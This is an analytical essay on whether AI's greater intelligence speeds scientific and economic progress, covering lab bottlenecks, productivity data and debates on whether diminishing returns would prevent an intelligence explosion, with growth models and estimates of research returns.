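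Better ideas need fewer tests for each success. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and the company's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's did. If the two lists were equally good, both successes would still fall on Co-Scientist's list 30 percent of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence that its choices were better. A real advantage of this kind would ease the testing bottleneck, because a laboratory where one candidate in 5 works needs only a quarter as many tests for each success as a laboratory where one in 20 works.

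In another of Google DeepMind's examples, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a group of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, Co-Scientist suggested five explanations and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to show that it was right and the other four were wrong.

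Fields that need no laboratory make a useful comparison because physical experiments don't slow the search for results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest possible network in which no point has more than a set number of links and every point can reach every other within a set number of steps. A computer can both generate and check these networks. A public table lists the best known network for 126 versions of the problem. In 2026, up to October 7, people replaced records in the table 192 times, and 80 of the 126 versions had a new record. Older updates are less completely documented, and the table doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

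Even in mathematics, people's ability to absorb results can limit progress. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. A computer can check a proof, but mathematicians still have to understand it before they can build on its ideas. Thang Luong, who led development of one of Google DeepMind's mathematical systems, calls this problem "proof indigestion".

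### Was the missing input judgement?

A lack of improvement would be evidence that intelligence wasn't the scarce input only if AI had supplied the kind of intelligence that was missing. It may not have done so for open-ended work. Scientists want hypotheses that are both sound and original, but according to Google DeepMind, AI agents tuned for caution can drift toward familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality are more likely to make errors. Nobody has yet found a way to make a model's confidence match its accuracy across open-ended scientific reasoning. More computing time doesn't necessarily help either. DeBardeleben describes a system that Pal and colleagues ran for up to 2,000 rounds of generating ideas. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped getting further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among them.

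NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months with Claude's help. Many of the results were correct but unremarkable until experts improved them. An ecologist predicted that one finding would "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz doesn't trust Claude to judge what is interesting.

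Greater intelligence could still help a great deal if the bottleneck is good judgement about what to study. DeBardeleben lists the choice of questions among the things that become scarce when reasoning is plentiful, but choosing questions also depends largely on reasoning. A model that only adds plausible hypotheses lengthens the backlog, but one that could recognise the one important hypothesis in a thousand would shorten it. Science would then be held back only by work that reasoning can't do, such as making measurements.

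### Why the economy looks much the same

Smith writes on Noahpinion that recent productivity growth has been "decently robust" but nothing amazing. For comparison, American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, as computers and the internet spread, and about half as fast from 2005 to 2019.

Even a large effect on one industry is hard to see in such figures. Suppose software development makes up 3 percent of the economy and AI raises its output by 30 percent. Total output would rise by 0.9 percent. Spread over three years, that would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

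The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other "frictions" for AI's slow effect. If she is right, the same AI should have a larger effect where there are fewer obstacles. Results from the company that He and colleagues studied partly fit this prediction. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones. However, old code is hard to change for technical reasons, so the comparison provides little evidence about laws or governments.

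In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend largely on changes in people and organizations. The history of electric power in American factories gives them some support. Factories had electric motors before 1900 but got most of the productivity benefit in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around them. A steam-powered factory had to place its machines along a shaft turned by a central engine. Replacing that engine with one large electric motor changed little, but separate motors let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work.

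Smith argues that AI could bring large gains even without better reasoning, partly by learning techniques that nobody has written down. Zeiss's mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on many small techniques, and each employee knows only some of them. Chinese companies similarly spent four decades learning to separate rare earth metals cheaply. If AI learned such techniques from recordings and sensor data, Smith argues, companies that lag behind could catch up much faster.

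This is a forecast, and it may be too hopeful about what sensors can record. According to Google DeepMind, AI models still lack much of the practical know-how that a scientist needs to get a difficult cell line to grow. Some scientists now write down their methods for AI agents to follow, but they can include only the steps they know they take. The success of Smith's plan would also depend mostly on memory and the amount of data, so it would be little evidence that greater intelligence brings large returns.

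It may also be too early to expect large effects. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March, 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run code for analysis. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 1.5 times as much as expected after three months of using AI and about twice as much after nine, so an early measurement would have missed much of the gain. Some of that growth may reflect better models rather than practice.

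People can explain away any disappointing result by saying it is too early to judge, unless they also say when it would be late enough. That explanation would become much less convincing if most researchers used capable AI agents for several years and the number of useful discoveries still didn't rise.

### Delay or permanent limit

The 2.5-fold maximum in the earlier calculation assumes that 40 percent of the project takes the same time however intelligent the researchers become. If they find a way to halve that time, the maximum rises to 5. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, objects that he gives no reason to be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei himself expects intelligence to get around many of them eventually, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon and how completely it will do so.

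Experiments can become faster when researchers learn what to measure. Those testing HIV drugs once had to wait to see which patients developed AIDS or died. In the 1990s, regulators began to accept evidence based on the amount of virus in the blood, which shows within months whether a drug is working. Greater intelligence could help find similar early signs for other diseases, but researchers have to follow patients for years to confirm that each sign is reliable. Better engineering can also speed up experiments. Blekhman describes a startup, Capable, that says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the laboratory's six parts, which also include rapid synthesis and testing on cells and mice.

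Missing data also often only delays progress, because clever people can design better instruments and learn more from old measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have tended to come in fields that already had good data. Some gaps are permanent, however, because no reasoning can recover the details of a rare event that nobody recorded and that left no trace.

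Intelligence helps less when complexity is intrinsic to a system. Better reasoning can't remove a system's randomness or chaos, though it may reveal a way to control the system without predicting it far ahead.

Human constraints are harder to classify. Regulators require long trials partly because nobody can reliably predict which drugs are safe. An AI with a good record of such predictions could justify shorter trials, but it would need years to build that record. DeBardeleben argues that some decisions also need a person or institution to take responsibility, which an AI can't yet do. That limit depends on what people will accept, so greater intelligence might never remove it, though a change in the law could within a year.

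Physical laws set permanent limits, but many technologies are still far from them. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use thousands of times as much energy for a basic operation. Better designs could therefore bring large improvements before reaching the physical limit.

The app stores suggest that people's attention is also a constraint, though Amodei doesn't list it separately. Greater intelligence could make apps better and help people find the ones that suit them, but people would still have only 24 hours a day to use them.

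## Would diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion?

Drug trials and regulation slow medical progress however clever the researchers are, but a company that uses AI to improve its own software doesn't have to test it on patients or get permits. If each improvement made the next one easier, AI could advance extremely fast while the rest of the world changed slowly.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

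The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument depends on repeating this step many times. An explosion also requires that the gains from each step don't shrink too quickly, which Good took for granted. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale of intelligence designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 120.

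### A rule for growth

A simple rule shows how much depends on the size of the gains:

improvement per unit of time = k × I^p

Here I is the machine's intelligence, k is a constant, and p determines how strongly current intelligence affects the speed of improvement. If p is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
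|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2 years |

When p is below 1, intelligence rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. At p = 2, for example, the doublings take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, for a total of 2 years.

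Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence. Something would stop the growth first, but the rule could still describe a very long climb before that. He also notes that growth could become infinite by a particular date only if the time between generations of AI shrank toward zero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation takes at least that long, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite by a particular date.

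### The logarithm in chess

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that p might be close to zero. Computing power has grown exponentially since the 1980s, and chess algorithms have improved at a similar pace. Yet the ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, so each doubling of the inputs added roughly the same number of points.

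Designing machines might work the same way. If the speed of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, where T is time. Between year 10 and year 100, that quantity rises 20-fold, compared with 10-fold for a straight line and more than 5,000-fold for an exponential that grows by 10 percent a year. Felten found it very plausible that machine design is like chess, though he didn't claim to know it, and he thought that believers in an explosion had to show otherwise.

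His conclusion depends on treating chess ratings as the unit of intelligence. The rating scale is logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. So while the ratings rose in a straight line, the programs' odds against any fixed opponent grew exponentially. Neither unit is obviously the right one, and p changes with the unit. An explosion depends on how much faster a better machine can improve its successor, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

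### Unsupported growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He emphasises that this requires rapid growth to last, and rapid growth often doesn't. In 1960, for example, researchers extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026.

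He adds that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. He also cites a study of Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, which found that, as in chess, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

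Thorstad then examines two well-known defences of the hypothesis. David Chalmers argued that as intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent systems increases at least proportionally. His example was Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Chalmers also treats Turing's talent for design as the same thing as intelligence.

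Nick Bostrom's defence of the intelligence explosion hypothesis includes a model in which AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable, so that its intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. To support this, he assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort was not constant.

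Thorstad's replies seriously weaken both defences, but they don't show that an explosion is impossible, because the workforce could grow faster than ideas become harder to find. Suppose the chip researchers of those decades had been programs running on the chips, so that each doubling of the number of transistors also doubled the workforce. Each doubling needed only about 15 percent more work than the one before, so with twice the workforce it would have taken about 57 percent as long, and 43 years of progress would have taken less than five.

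That calculation leaves out the years needed to build chip factories, so the debate has moved to software. But it shows that even diminishing returns that are severe by ordinary standards wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion.

### No single law of returns

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the logarithmic objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He looked at many cases in which intelligence or effort produced results and found that the returns followed different curves. Chess ratings rose with the logarithm of computing power, but Intel's chips improved faster than its research spending grew. He concluded that nobody can pick one familiar curve and assume that self-improving AI will follow it.

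Even in chess, hardware explains only part of the improvement. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2700. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Felten counted better algorithms as another exponential input, but algorithms are also a product of thinking. According to Yudkowsky, enthusiasts made these improvements with little effort compared with what Intel put into chips.

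His main positive evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If a blind process could keep improving brains without steeply rising effort, he argues, intelligent designers who also improve themselves should do much better. The evidence is suggestive but hard to measure, as he admits. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, and improvements that came easily through evolution may be hard to engineer.

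Yudkowsky later added an example from Go. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the earlier version that had beaten one of the world's best players. He recalls that it spent only about half an hour at a human level. Its returns were diminishing too, but the gap between a competent player and a champion was small compared with its total improvement.

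So diminishing returns don't guarantee that AI would stay near the human level for long. However, AlphaGo Zero used a fixed learning method and didn't design a better one. Its success shows that a machine can pass people quickly, which is a weaker claim than Good's.

### Measuring the returns to AI research

Economists have since tried to estimate the returns from the history of software. They usually assume that

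improvement per unit of time ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of AI software and E is the size of the research workforce. The number β expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ how much extra researchers help. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. The growth rule then applies with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

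*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an estimate of 0.83 for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports higher values in other areas, including about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Only the range for language models, from 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1.

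*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the newest estimate, 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. It estimates that AI software became about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the number of research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The central estimate of 1.07 is barely enough for acceleration.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and r stayed at about 1.4, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that it would at most double the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress would take about two years to become ten times as fast.

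With λ at 1 and r at 1.07, it would take more than seven years. By then, software would have to be about two million billion times as efficient as at the start, which may not be possible. Growth with r just above 1 would therefore meet the mathematical definition of an explosion but might not look like one in practice.

Tadepalli also questions whether greater efficiency is enough. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and argues that AI must also keep learning to do tasks that only people could do before. Otherwise, the tasks left to people would slow overall progress. Efficiency must still improve, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks as AI learned to do them.

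He estimates that AI is gaining new abilities more than fast enough, with returns of 3.45 when only 1 is needed, though the range again includes values below 1. Efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80 percent of his simulations. Both held in 49 percent, but he warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion.

All these estimates have a serious weakness because they come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the added computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few techniques that help most at large scale. If so, r could be well below its historical value when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial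 training, so the true value could be higher.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that if AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, self-improvement will stall no matter how many researchers there are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest models. Nobody yet knows whether they must, because small experiments sometimes show researchers what will work at a large scale.

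AI companies are starting to produce more direct evidence. Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. The distance to those limits determines how large an explosion could be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that efficiency could rise between a million-fold and ten-million-billion-fold before reaching them. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress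 into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are guesses based on uncertain inputs, but they show that someone can expect both an explosion and a limit.

### Smarter machines and a better world

Whether intelligence can keep rising is a separate question from whether it will keep improving people's lives. Felten observed that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without making anyone ten billion times happier. Each doubling improved the things people value, such as health and comfort, only a little.

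Even with diminishing returns to intelligence in the outside world, outcomes could improve very rapidly if intelligence grew fast enough. Suppose that each doubling of intelligence brings the same benefit. In the earlier table, ten doublings would take 75 years if p were 0.5, ten years if it were 1 and two years if it were 2. Only a hard ceiling on the benefits would stop outcomes from improving, however fast intelligence grew. Large gains might also come without greater intelligence, as in Smith's forecast for machines that reason no better than people.

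The estimates of r provide little evidence about these benefits because they mostly measure efficiency, or how few resources AI needs to do work of a given quality. Ord calls growth of this kind a "labour explosion", which would supply many more researchers of the same ability. Thorstad argues that anyone who measures intelligence by computing power also has to explain why a machine that scores a thousand times higher on that measure would have extraordinary powers.

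Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion very seriously but accept that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. This delay could also be dangerous. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer a vaccine.
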